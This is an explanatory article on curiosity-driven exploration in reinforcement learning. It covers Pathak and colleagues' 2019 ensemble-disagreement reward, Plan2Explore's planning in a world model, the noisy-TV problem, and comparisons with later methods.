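# Exploration by model disagreement: Deepak Pathak's 2019 method and Plan2Explore

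## Curiosity rewards and the problem of noise

Exploration by model disagreement is a technique in reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program, sometimes one that controls a robot) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The technique guides the agent when it has no task yet, or when it succeeds too rarely to learn from success. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) trained several models to predict what would happen next, and rewarded the agent for actions whose outcomes the models predicted differently. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) applied the idea within a world model, a learned simulator of the agent's surroundings. Their agent, Plan2Explore, first uses the simulator to find actions likely to produce disagreement before taking them, and later uses it to learn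 tasks that played no part in the exploration.

Deepak Pathak is an author of both papers. In 2019 he was completing a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, and Pathak and colleagues acknowledge on their project page that he did part of the work as an intern at Facebook AI Research. Dhiraj Gandhi, an equal contributor to the 2019 paper, was at Carnegie Mellon University, and Abhinav Gupta was at Carnegie Mellon and Facebook. Ramanan Sekar and Oleh Rybkin of the University of Pennsylvania led Plan2Explore as equal contributors. Their co-authors were Kostas Daniilidis of Pennsylvania, Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley, Danijar Hafner of Google Research and the University of Toronto, and Pathak, by then affiliated with Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Research. Lindahl (2026), writing for Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute in June, describes Pathak as the university's Raj Reddy Associate Professor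 of Robotics and as co-founder and chief executive of Skild AI, a start-up building a general-purpose model for robots.

### Why an agent needs a reason to explore

A robot arm, for example, might work over a table that holds a cup and a bin, with a camera above. At each step, the arm's software takes in the camera image and picks a movement using a policy, a learned rule that is usually a neural network. The task reward is the score the designer gives for doing the job, say 1 when the cup lands in the bin and 0 at every other moment. An intrinsic reward is a score the software computes for itself, such as a bonus for producing an image unlike any it has stored. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total of these rewards over time.

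An untrained robot arm moves almost randomly, so it rarely puts a cup in a bin. When every attempt scores 0, the learning algorithm has no better attempts to reinforce. The designer could give partial credit for approaching the cup or closing the gripper, but partial credit is hard to design well, and each task needs its own. An intrinsic reward varies from step to step even while the task reward stays at zero, so the algorithm still has a signal to learn from.

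Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, showed that random actions can fail to find a distant reward. Their agent had to find a vest in a nine-room maze built in the video game Doom, seeing only what a player would see. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the vest and nothing otherwise, and each attempt lasted at most 2,100 steps. When the agent started each attempt from one of 17 places across the map, some of them near the vest, occasional random actions found it fairly often. When the agent always started in a room at least 270 steps from the vest, a standard algorithm with no curiosity reward scored zero.

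### Curiosity as prediction error

The 2017 remedy from Pathak's group was to reward surprise, an idea Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed in 1991. Alongside the policy, the group trained a forward model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and the chosen action. The intrinsic reward is the size of the model's prediction error. The model predicts badly in unfamiliar rooms, so the reward there is high. As the agent revisits a room, the model gets more examples and predicts better, and the reward shrinks toward zero.

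The group's own contribution was choosing what to predict. A camera image has thousands of pixel values, most of them irrelevant. In their example, an agent watches leaves move in a breeze. No model will predict the pixels of every leaf correctly, so a reward for pixel error would keep the agent in front of the tree indefinitely. They wanted the model to predict only what the agent controls and what can affect the agent, such as a car driven by someone else.

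To obtain such features without designing them by hand, Pathak and colleagues trained an encoder, written φ, which compresses each state (the current image and the three before it) into 288 numbers. They trained it together with an inverse model, which receives the encodings of two successive states and has to guess the action that came between them. Moving leaves are no help with that guess, so nothing in the training pushes the encoder to keep them. The forward model then makes its predictions in the encoded space, and the reward is

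r = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where s′ is the next state, φ(s′) its actual encoding, φ̂(s′) the encoding that the forward model predicted, and η a scaling constant.

With this reward added to the task reward, the agent that started 270 steps from the vest learned to reach it every time. From a room 350 steps away, it got a perfect score in 66% of runs, which presumably means two out of three, since the researchers ran each method three times. When they replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise, the agent still got a perfect score from the 270-step room. A version that predicted raw pixels had solved the same task without the noise but did much worse with it.

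### A television with a remote control

The oldest worry about curiosity rewards is white noise on a screen. No frame of static is predictable, so a reward for surprise keeps an agent watching indefinitely. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem or a stochastic trap. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it back to the first prediction-error rewards of 1991, and notes that an early remedy was to reward a fall in the error over time. Static would then earn nothing because it never becomes more predictable. Pathak's group knew of that remedy in 2017 but saw no computationally feasible way to measure such progress. They used learned features to avoid the problem instead, and their test with a patch of white noise suggested that this worked.

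It works only while the agent cannot affect the noise. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), joint first authors Burda, Edwards and Pathak and their colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. With inverse-model features, the agent scored more game points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, although it was not trained on the points. The researchers suspect this is partly because game designers lay out their games so that a player who seeks novelty also makes progress.

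But they also pointed out a flaw in the reward. Even a perfect forward model, which assigns the correct probability to every possible next state, cannot predict exactly which state will follow when the transition is random. If the reward is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the state that occurred, its average under a perfect model equals the entropy of the transition, a measure of how random the outcome is. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore seek out the most random transitions it can find, and training the forward model further will not fix this.

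Burda and colleagues tested for the flaw in a maze of nine rooms, with the goal in the room furthest from the start. Agents with a curiosity reward typically learned to reach the goal every time, while agents with only the task reward never found it. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel.

The 2017 features no longer protect against noise once the agent has a remote control. The inverse model must now infer from the change in the picture that the agent pressed the button. Because the encoder processes the states before and after the press separately, the features must retain some information about the picture for the change to be detectable. The forward model then has to predict that information, and it fails at every press. The agent can therefore keep generating surprise by pressing the button,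 without moving.

In the experiment, the television drastically slowed learning, both with inverse-model features and with features from a fixed random network. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when given enough time. The authors built this artificial case because they had not seen the effect in their games. They were also concerned about a broader problem: a weak forward model, or a view that hides part of the scene, can make a deterministic environment look random and have the same effect.

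(The inverse-model features have a second weakness, which the same study mentions in passing. They may leave out things that matter but that the agent cannot immediately influence. The car with another driver is one of the things that Pathak's group wanted to keep, yet guessing one's own last action seldom requires knowing where the other car is.)

### A coin and an unopened box

The television example shows that prediction error doesn't distinguish uncertainty that observation can remove from uncertainty that it can't. Suppose an agent has a fair coin and a closed box that holds either a ball or nothing. Before the agent opens the box or tosses the coin, the best forecast for each is fifty-fifty. If a ball or heads counts as 1 and the alternative as 0, a forward model that predicts 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 in both cases. Once the agent has looked in the box, the error there drops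 to zero and stays at zero, but the error for the coin is still 0.25 on the millionth toss.

Uncertainty about the box is epistemic, which means that more data would remove it. Uncertainty about the next toss is aleatoric, which means that it comes from randomness in the environment and no amount of data would remove it. Many real situations involve both. With a bent coin, an agent can learn from early tosses how strongly the coin favours heads, after which only aleatoric uncertainty remains. An exploring agent should seek out epistemic uncertainty, because it can learn something by reducing it. Prediction error combines the two kinds, so on a first encounter the agent cannot tell from an error of 0.25 whether it is facing the box or the coin.

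Hou, An and Du (2025) still describe robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. Most of the methods they review either make strong assumptions about which states count as similar or need a great deal of data before they can filter out the noise, which dominates exploration until then.

### Asking a committee

The 2019 paper took its approach from active learning, where a learner has many unlabelled examples but labels are expensive, so it must choose which examples to have labelled. *Query by committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training a committee of models on the same data and requesting a label for the example on which they disagree most.

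They illustrated the reasoning with a guessing game. A teacher has a secret number between 0 and 1, and the learner guesses numbers and hears "higher" or "lower". The answers narrow the secret to an interval. If the learner guesses at random, most guesses soon fall outside that interval, so their answers add no information. After ten random guesses, the interval still covers about a sixth of the original range on average. Guessing the midpoint halves the interval each time, leaving about a thousandth of the range after ten guesses. Each midpoint guess yields exactly one bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no answer can give.

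For most models nobody can compute the midpoint, because the set of rules that fit the data so far has a complicated shape. Seung and colleagues approximated it with a committee. They drew an even number of models at random from the rules that fit every label so far, then looked for an input that half of them classified as positive and half as negative. Either answer eliminates about half of the remaining rules, and the approximation improves as the committee grows. They tested the method on two problems, this game and a simple neural network learning to imitate another. In both, the error fell exponentially with the number of questions, but much more slowly when the questions were random.

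An agent cannot apply this recipe unchanged. The 1992 learner could query any input, whereas a robot must reach a situation before it can observe what happens there, so it needs a policy that leads it to situations where the models disagree. More seriously, Seung and colleagues assumed a teacher whose yes-or-no answers are always correct and a true rule that the models can represent exactly. Under these assumptions, no answers are random and all disagreement is epistemic. The case for the 2019 method depends on disagreement remaining a good guide when the answers are random, which their results could not settle.

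### Two faults in the earlier methods

In 2019, Pathak and colleagues had two complaints about existing curiosity rewards, including Pathak's own. One was that the agent gets stuck on noise. They noted that a robot can meet noise in what it observes (a television showing static), in its own movements (a gripper that slips), and in the results of its actions (a coin that it flips). An agent can also get stuck on things that are not random but are very hard to predict. When an arm picks up a bunch of keys, its prediction error may never fall, and it could keep playing with the keys and ignore every other object on the table. Forward models that predict a range of outcomes had handled randomness when the state was a short list of numbers, but they were hard to scale up to images.

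The other complaint, which Pathak and his coauthors considered the bigger issue, was slow learning. When the arm pushes one object into another, the software computes a prediction-error reward by comparing its forecast with the camera image after the collision. That image depends on physics the agent does not know, so the agent has no formula linking a small change in the push to a change in the reward. It can only try a push, receive a single number, and shift the policy toward pushes that happened to score well. The resulting estimates of how to improve the policy are so erratic that the agent needs a very large number of trials to average them out, and each trial on a physical robot takes time. Active learning avoids the wait because it can measure a committee's disagreement about an example before anyone supplies the label.

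## Measuring novelty by disagreement between models

Pathak and colleagues used a committee of five forward models. Their predictions match in situations like those the agent has often met, because all five have learned what happens next. In an unfamiliar situation the predictions differ, and their spread is the intrinsic reward.

### Computing the reward

The models predict an encoding of the next state instead of its pixels. In the video games and mazes, the encoder φ was a network with fixed random weights. On the physical robot, it was a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs. Neither encoder has to filter out noise, as the 2017 features had to, because the reward itself is meant to cope with it.

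Five models with the same starting weights and the same data would make the same predictions and never disagree. The researchers therefore give each model different random starting weights. They also train each on its own resample of the agent's experience, drawn at random with replacement, so one transition may appear twice in one model's data and not at all in another's. After each stretch of exploration, all the models train on what the agent has just seen. The reward for taking action a in state s is

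r(s, a) = (1/K) · Σₖ ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

where K is the number of models, fₖ(s, a) is the prediction of model k, and f̄(s, a) is the average of all K predictions. This is the variance of the predictions, added up over all the numbers in the encoding. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on this reward, with later rewards counting for less.

Unlike the 2017 reward, this formula does not include the actual next state, s′. The models use s′ only during training. After training, the software can compute the disagreement from a state and a candidate action, even one the agent has never taken.

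### A fixed outcome and a random one

Suppose the next state is a single number, and five untrained models predict 1, 6, 3, 9 and 2. Their average is 4.2, and the reward is their variance, 8.56. If the action always leads to 4, all five models predict 4 after enough training, and the reward is 0. Disagreement and prediction error are almost the same signal when nothing is random, and here the models' average squared error also falls, from 8.6 to 0.

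Now suppose the action leads to 0 or 10 at even odds. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average, 5, and is then wrong by 5 every time. Its squared error stays near 25 however long it trains. But all five models approach the same average, so their disagreement shrinks. If each model simply predicts the average of n resampled outcomes, the variance between the models is roughly 25/n:

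| Visits | Squared prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 25 | about 2.5 |
| 100 | about 25 | about 0.25 |
| 1,000 | about 25 | about 0.025 |

The 2019 paper's central argument is that random outcomes stop attracting the agent because the models converge on the mean, but this can happen slowly. In the example, if the disagreement in an unexplored area is 0.1, an agent comparing the two rewards will prefer the random action until it has tried it about 250 times. If the outcomes were 0 and 100 instead, the variance would be a hundred times larger and the agent would need about 25,000 tries.

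The 25/n rule fails for the earliest visits. After one toss, every resample contains only that toss, so five simple averages would all be 0 or all be 10, and both are wrong. Real networks still differ at that point because of their starting weights. Each network also applies what it learns about one state to similar states, so the example shows only the direction of the effect and its rough pace.

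Bai, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object to the averaging itself. If one road to a goal goes left and another goes right, a model that outputs one deterministic prediction will predict a path through the middle, which nobody takes. Training several such models doesn't help, since each one averages. They are right, and this averaging limits what disagreement can reward. Once the models agree on 5, the agent gets no reward for finding out whether the outcomes are always either 0 or 10 or are spread evenly between them, even though it could still learn this.

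Their own remedy has a different problem, though. They train a model that can represent several distinct outcomes, and reward the agent more when the model assigned a lower probability to what happened. This reward still measures surprise, so the agent is still drawn to random transitions, the problem Burda and colleagues described.

### Disagreement as information gain

The 2019 paper justified the reward by intuition and experiment. Sekar and colleagues added a derivation when they used disagreement in Plan2Explore. They start from information gain: how much the agent should expect the next observation to reduce its uncertainty about the model's parameters. For the encoding h of the next image and unknown parameters w, it is

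I(h; w | s, a) = H(h | s, a) − H(h | w, s, a)

where H is entropy. The first term is the total uncertainty about what comes next. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the right parameters, which is aleatoric. Subtracting it leaves the epistemic part.

For both the closed box and the fair coin from the previous section, the agent's total uncertainty before looking is ln 2, or 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). Knowing the right parameters for the box means knowing whether the ball is inside, so no uncertainty remains and the gain is 0.69 − 0 = 0.69 nats. Knowing that the coin is fair doesn't help predict the next toss, so the gain is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0.

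Sekar and colleagues get from this formula to a variance in two steps. First, they treat each model's prediction as the centre of a Gaussian, or bell curve, of fixed width. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its width, so the second term is constant and the agent only has to maximise the first, the entropy of the mixture of all five bell curves. That entropy has no closed-form expression suitable for optimisation. Second, because the mixture is more spread out when the centres are farther apart, they use the variance of the centres as a stand-in for its entropy.

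Both steps lose something. When a prediction is a single number and the agent's beliefs about its mean are themselves Gaussian, the information gain can be written out:

gain = ½ · ln(1 + V/σ²)

where V is the disagreement and σ² is the variance of the noise. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, proved that under Gaussian noise a sum of such terms, over time steps and over the dimensions of the state, is an upper limit on what a whole trajectory can teach. Their exploration algorithm maximises that sum.

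Suppose two actions both have a disagreement of 1, but the noise variance is 1 for the first and 25 for the second. The gain is 0.35 nats for the first and only 0.02 nats for the second, because one very noisy observation reveals little about the mean. Plan2Explore gives both actions the same reward. Sekar and colleagues remark that the fixed width can still be used where noise varies from state to state, and that it then measures the information gained about the mean prediction. But this calculation of the gain assumes that all observations are equally noisy. An agent needs 25 times as many observations to estimate a mean with the same precision when the noise variance is 25 as when it is 1.

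The missing logarithm matters even where the noise is constant. With σ² = 1, one step with a disagreement of 9 yields at most 1.15 nats of information, while three steps with a disagreement of 2 each yield up to 1.65. Summing the plain variances instead favours the single step, by 9 to 6. With five equally likely models, an observation can yield at most ln 5, about 1.6 nats, because that is the total uncertainty about which model is right. Variance has no upper limit, so an agent that maximises it can overvalue a few extreme disagreements.

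Information gain can be estimated more faithfully if each model predicts how noisy the outcome will be as well as its mean. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) estimate it by subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the averaged prediction. In a small regression problem with one especially noisy region, the total predicted uncertainty peaked in that region although the models had plenty of data there, while the estimated information gain stayed low. Plain disagreement also leaves out the noise that each model expects, so it does not treat noise itself as novelty, but it does not discount noisy observations as information gain does.

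Caron and colleagues also proved that information gain falls to zero as data accumulates. They say earlier work, including Plan2Explore, had not analysed this formally. The rate depends on the problem; for one standard family of smooth functions, the guaranteed rate is n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations, d the number of inputs and α a measure of smoothness. At that rate, with α = 2, halving the information gain takes 8 times as much data for two inputs and 4,096 times as much for twenty. The proof covers exact Bayesian learning, so it supports the idea behind disagreement but guarantees nothing about five neural networks.

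### The 2019 experiments

Pathak and colleagues first checked whether disagreement works as well as earlier curiosity rewards when there is little noise. They trained agents on ordinary Atari games with the intrinsic reward alone, and used the game score only to evaluate them. In most games, disagreement did as well as the earlier rewards or slightly better.

They also tried two variants that were simpler or needed less compute. One rewarded the variance of the models' prediction errors instead of the variance of their predictions, and did much worse. Two models can disagree and still have equal errors. If the outcome is 4, predictions of 1 and 7 are both off by 3, so this variant gives no reward. The other variant used dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network on each pass, and measured the disagreement among the resulting outputs. It did worse than the true ensemble in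 the noisy games described below, and the researchers suspected that dropout does not estimate uncertainty well in practice.

Pathak and his colleagues first tested the method's response to noise using MNIST handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by another 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ideal reward would end up equal for both. Prediction error stayed higher for the 1s, whereas disagreement fell almost to zero for both. This confirms the convergence argument on images. However, each episode lasts one step and the agent has nowhere to go, so the experiment does not measure how much time an exploring agent would waste before the reward fades.

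The maze experiment does involve such a choice. The researchers used the maze in which Burda and colleagues had placed a television with a remote control, and trained agents on the intrinsic reward plus a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Disagreement and prediction error did about equally well without the television, but disagreement did better with it.

In the last noise test, the Atari controls were "sticky", so at each step the game carried out either the chosen action or the previous one, with equal probability. Disagreement again beat the earlier methods. In Pong, it started slightly more slowly than prediction error with random features, then overtook it. This test differs from one with a television, however, because sticky controls spread randomness across the whole game instead of concentrating it in one place where an agent can get stuck.

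These results support the claim that disagreement handles noise better than prediction error does. The size of the advantage is unclear because Pathak and colleagues present the comparisons as curves and do not state how many runs each curve averages. Atari scores also measure exploration only indirectly, as Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) found with the game Bank Heist in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*. In the game, a getaway car drives through mazes and robs banks, which move to random positions whenever the car leaves one maze and enters another. An agent with the 2017 curiosity reward learned to keep leaving and entering mazes while dropping dynamite. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but the share of the maze it covered dropped sharply.

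### Subtracting the noise from the error

A single model can also filter out noise if it estimates how much of its error is unavoidable. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained one network to predict both the next state and how noisy that state will be. The reward is the squared error minus the predicted noise variance. For the action that leads to 0 or 10, the network learns to predict 5 with a noise variance of 25, so the reward settles at 25 − 25 = 0.

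In a grid of rooms, a noisy television barely affected these agents, but it greatly reduced the number of states visited by an agent with a plain prediction-error reward. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate may be unreliable on data unlike the training data, which an agent keeps encountering if it explores successfully.

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) train a second network, the critic, to predict the error that will remain after learning. The reward is the current error minus the critic's estimate. They reason that learning how hard something is to predict is easier than learning to predict it. In their test, half of a 30-by-30 grid showed a fixed pattern in each cell and the other half showed random patterns. The critic's estimate for the random half was within 5% of the true noise level by step 400 of 35,000.

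The world model's final error on the learnable half was 1.858 ± 0.080 over five runs, against 2.220 ± 0.109 for the best competing method and 2.348 ± 0.377 for random wandering. Bhaskara and Wang compared only methods with a single world model, which excluded ensembles, so the result does not show whether a critic works better than disagreement.

Hou and colleagues did make that comparison, in a paper that first appeared in 2025 and was revised in 2026. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, returns to the old idea of rewarding a fall in prediction error. One network predicts the next observation, and a second learns to predict the error the first made before its latest update. The reward is the second network's estimate minus the first network's current error, both on a logarithmic scale. The expected reward for random outcomes is about zero from early on, so the agent does not have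 to wait for several models to converge.

They call this reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but their theorem is somewhat weaker. They prove, under an assumption about the form of the errors, that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and that the two reach zero together.

Their most useful test for judging disagreement is MountainCar, a simulation of a car in a valley with two state variables, position and velocity. They removed the usual rewards, placed three new ones at random, divided the possible states into 100 bins and counted how many bins each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent has an extra control. When its value is above zero, the car stays where it is and the agent receives a random observation. The figures are averages over five runs:

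| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% ± 2.0 | 61.0% ± 5.0 |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% ± 9.1 | 67.0% ± 14.6 |
| Curiosity with 2017 features | 90.9% ± 5.1 | 12.8% ± 3.2 |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33.0% ± 12.3 | 13.2% ± 4.6 |

Disagreement had the highest coverage of all the methods without noise, and the second highest with it. Its drop of 30 points is large compared with the spread between runs, so disagreement does not make an agent immune to noise. Learning Progress Monitoring's lead in the noisy version is less certain, because it is 6 points, with a spread of 14.6 and only five runs. Part of every method's loss may also come from the test's design, since the car does not move while the extra control is on, whatever the agent's reward.

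The slow decline of 25/n is one likely reason for the ensemble's loss. Another possible reason, which the coin example doesn't cover, is that each random observation becomes the input for the next prediction. If none of the five models has seen anything like that input, they can disagree about what follows. A source of endless new pictures could therefore keep producing disagreement even after the models have agreed on the average picture. In two-variable MountainCar, unfamiliar inputs should run out fairly soon, but with camera images they might last much longer.

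### The cost of several models

Five models take more computation to train and query than one. Bhaskara and Wang describe the 2019 method as robust to noise but "substantially more expensive computationally" than curiosity with a single model. Hou and colleagues also list the extra computation for multiple models as a drawback, though they give no timings. Their method needs two networks, and the critic also needs two.

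Plan2Explore avoids most of the extra computation of an ensemble by duplicating only a small part of the system. It has one world model, which includes the image encoder and the network that carries the internal state forward in time, and an ensemble of five small prediction heads, each with two hidden layers. Each head takes the internal state and an action, and predicts the 1,024 numbers that the encoder will produce from the next image. Sekar and colleagues train the heads in parallel and report that they add little computation, but also give no timings. They tried having the heads predict parts of the internal state instead, but predicting the image encoding worked better, possibly because predicting so many numbers requires larger heads. They also multiply the disagreement by 10,000, which improved performance in some environments.

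The ensemble takes less computation, but it measures less of the agent's ignorance. All five heads predict from the same internal state, so they can disagree only about what follows from it, and an error in that state affects them all. If the world model represents a full cup and an empty cup in the same way, the heads receive identical inputs for both. They will all learn to predict the average result of the robot tipping the cup over, and the reward will fade as it does for a coin, even though a better representation would have made the outcome predictable.

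## Learning to seek disagreement before reaching it

The disagreement formula doesn't use the real next state, so the software can compute the reward before the agent acts. It can also compute how the reward would change if the action changed slightly. Pathak and colleagues used this to address their second complaint about curiosity, that the policy learns too slowly by trial and error.

### A gradient through the models

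Suppose a robot arm is about to push a block, and two forward models predict how far it will slide. One predicts twice the length of the push, and the other predicts five times. For a push of length a, the reward is the variance of the two predictions, 2.25a². At a = 1 the slope is 4.5, so lengthening the push by 0.1 should raise the reward by about 0.45. The software computes this slope from the models alone, before the arm moves.

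Real forward models are neural networks, and backpropagation (the standard procedure for training such networks) computes the slope through them in the same way. It then continues back through the policy network that chose the push and computes which way to change each weight there to increase the reward. A prediction-error reward doesn't allow this, because it depends on where the block actually stops.

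Pathak and colleagues alternate between two optimisation problems. With the policy held fixed, they train the models to minimise their average prediction error:

(1/K) · Σₖ ‖fₖ(s, a) − s′‖

With the models held fixed, they train the policy π to maximise the disagreement r(s, a), where a = π(s).

The real outcome s′ appears only in the first problem. In the second, the gradient is exact for continuous actions even if the models are badly wrong about the world, because the reward is computed from the models' predictions.

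The slope can be calculated only if small changes in the policy's weights change the action smoothly. For continuous actions, such as the length of a push, the policy outputs one definite action, and the agent sometimes takes a random one instead. Discrete actions don't meet this condition, because raising the probability of "grasp" from 0.60 to 0.61 usually leaves the choice unchanged. Pathak and colleagues therefore used the straight-through estimator, which gives the models the discrete choice but calculates the slope as if they had received the underlying probabilities. The resulting slope is approximate, but they found that it worked well in practice.

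### From a racing game to a robot arm

Pathak and his colleagues first tried the direct gradient in Enduro, an Atari game in which the player steers a car past rivals. Steering depends mostly on the next moment, but the player's actions also have longer-term consequences. They therefore combined the direct gradient with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm they had used to train their other agents. With the same disagreement reward, the combination learned faster than PPO alone.

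The other two experiments used the direct gradient without reinforcement learning. A robot arm worked over a table. The policy received an image with colour and depth, then chose one of 224 × 224 locations, one of 16 angles, and whether to push or grasp, giving about 1.6 million possible actions. Pathak and colleagues measured exploration by how often the arm touched an object, but did not reward it for doing so.

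In simulation, with a single object on the table, the policy learned to touch the object about ten times faster with the direct gradient than with REINFORCE, a basic trial-and-error method. Both versions were trained to maximise disagreement, so the difference comes from the optimiser.

The physical robot was a Sawyer arm with three objects in front of it, drawn from a set of 20. It learned to interact with them in fewer than 1,000 attempts. The researchers tested the policy it had learned after 700 attempts for 80 actions on ten new objects. About 67% of its actions touched an object, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a curiosity policy.

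The robot comparison is harder to interpret because the curiosity policy used both a different reward, prediction error, and a different optimiser, REINFORCE. It scored 1%, far below chance, and Pathak and colleagues suspect that it collapsed. The experiment shows that their full method can work on a real arm within a few hundred attempts, but it gives little evidence of how well prediction error would have done with a better optimiser.

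In the arm experiments, each push or grasp was a separate one-step problem. Suppose that an unfamiliar object lies in a closed drawer, and that the arm has already opened the drawer a hundred times. All five models' predictions about opening it agree, so the immediate reward is close to zero and a one-step policy would not favor opening it, even though the object is inside. Pathak and colleagues formulated a version for longer horizons, which feeds each predicted state back into the models as the next input, but they left it for future work because long-range prediction from images was still unsolved.

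### Planning inside a world model

Plan2Explore plans further ahead by predicting compact internal states, called latent states, instead of images. An encoder compresses each camera image. A single image cannot show how fast a leg is swinging, so a recurrent network combines the compressed image with the previous latent state and the last action to produce a new latent state.

The same network can predict the next internal state without using the next image. Sekar and colleagues call the version that uses the image the posterior dynamics and the version that doesn't the prior dynamics. Training makes the two versions' predictions more similar. It also trains a decoder to reconstruct the image from the internal state, so that the state retains information from the image. Once trained, the prior dynamics can run on its own output for many steps, which researchers call imagination.

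Two more networks learn how to act inside this simulator. The actor, or policy, maps an internal state to an action. The value network estimates how much reward the actor will collect from a given internal state onwards. Both come from Dreamer, the agent that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) built in *Dream to Control* to learn ordinary tasks in imagination.

Dreamer imagines only 15 steps ahead, and each action lasts for two steps of the simulated environment, so an imagined trajectory covers 30 steps of a 1,000-step episode. The value network accounts for everything later. In its simplest form, the quantity that Plan2Explore's actor maximises is

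D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ¹⁴D₁₅ + γ¹⁵v(s₁₆)

where Dᵢ is the disagreement at imagined step i, v(s₁₆) is the value network's estimate for the state that follows, and γ = 0.99 discounts later rewards. (Dreamer averages several such sums, which switch to the value network after different numbers of steps.) If disagreement were equal at every step, 86% of the discounted total would lie beyond the fifteenth, so the value network matters a great deal. When Hafner and colleagues removed it from Dreamer, the agent became short-sighted and succeeded only at tasks where quick reactions are enough, such as walking.

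Exploration starts with a few episodes of random actions. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Train the world model on all the data collected so far.
2. Train the five one-step predictors on the same data.
3. Train the actor and the value network in imagination. Each imagined trajectory begins at an internal state from a recorded episode. The actor picks actions, the world model predicts the states that follow, and the disagreement of the five predictors is the reward. The gradient runs back through the predicted states into the actor, while the world model stays fixed.
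4. Let the actor control the real agent, and add what happens to the data.

In the drawer example, opening the drawer still earns almost no reward. But the imagined trajectory continues until the hand is inside the drawer, where the predictors disagree, and the gradient from that later reward reaches the earlier decision to open it.

Later work suggests that imagined trials matter more here than the direct gradient. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version of Dreamer, which trains its actor with REINFORCE for both continuous and discrete actions. It still learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. REINFORCE needs many trials, but imagined trials require only computation. The models for the simulated arm could likewise have scored thousands of pushes that the arm never made. Pathak and colleagues did not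 report a version in which REINFORCE learned from such pushes, so some of the tenfold gain may come from scoring actions without trying them.

### Expected and retrospective novelty

Sekar and colleagues describe earlier curiosity methods as retrospective. The agent finds a new state by chance, receives a reward, and learns to return, but by then the state is less novel. Plan2Explore instead looks for states that it predicts will be novel when it arrives. The 2019 agent's reward could also be computed in advance, but when the agent was trained with PPO, its policy learned only from states it had visited.

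To test the value of looking ahead, Sekar and colleagues built a variant called Retrospective Disagreement. Each agent explored eight simulated control tasks for a million steps without a task reward. It then received the reward function and 150,000 more steps to adapt, which is known as few-shot adaptation. Plan2Explore averaged 643.7 out of a possible 1,000, and the variant averaged 258.8.

The benefit varied greatly between tasks. Plan2Explore scored 893 at making a two-legged figure walk, and the variant scored 821. At swinging up a pendulum, which requires building momentum over many steps, they scored 772 and 21. In one task that involved reaching for a target, the variant scored 104, less than the 359 of an agent that had explored at random.

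In the code that Sekar and colleagues published, the variant keeps the disagreement reward and the world model, but it imagines one step instead of 15 and leaves the value network's estimates out of its training targets. The experiment therefore tests the effect of looking further ahead separately from the choice of reward. It does not separate the effects of the 15 imagined steps and the value network, because the variant lacks both.

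The comparison also doesn't quite test expected novelty against retrospective novelty, because the variant still looks ahead by one step when it computes disagreement for actions it has not taken. A conventional agent, such as the one trained with PPO in 2019, learns only from real experience but does count later rewards. Sekar and colleagues liken their variant to Q-learning, a classic method that learns the long-term value of each action, but the variant leaves out the kind of value estimate that Q-learning depends on. The gap of 385 points is good evidence against short-sighted exploration, but it probably overstates the advantage over a retrospective agent that can plan for later rewards.

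*Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) provides a fairer comparison. Its method, MAX, plans toward disagreement in an ensemble, but receives a short list of numbers as its state instead of images. The paper compares MAX with a reactive version that used the same disagreement measure and reinforcement learning algorithm but trained its policy only on recorded experience, while MAX also trained its policy on imagined experience. In a U-shaped maze, a simulated four-legged robot using MAX reached the far end within 40 episodes, by which point the reactive agents had gone only about halfway. The data from MAX also produced better models for making a simulated cheetah run and flip.

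Shyam and colleagues also found that this kind of planning has a flaw, because it adds up disagreement along an imagined route without accounting for what the agent would learn on the way. In a chain of 50 states, MAX sometimes planned to go back and forth between two uncertain states when it could have visited many different ones. Plan2Explore also keeps its predictors fixed during imagination, so it can count the same novelty twice.

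### Errors in imagination

When the planner feeds predictions back into the world model, its estimates are only as good as the imagined states. A small error at the first step changes the input to the second, and the errors can grow with each step. None of the methods that Shyam and colleagues tried could learn to do a task in the ant maze using only the learned models, and they named compounding errors as one reason. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) still list such errors among the field's persistent challenges in their survey, *World Models*.

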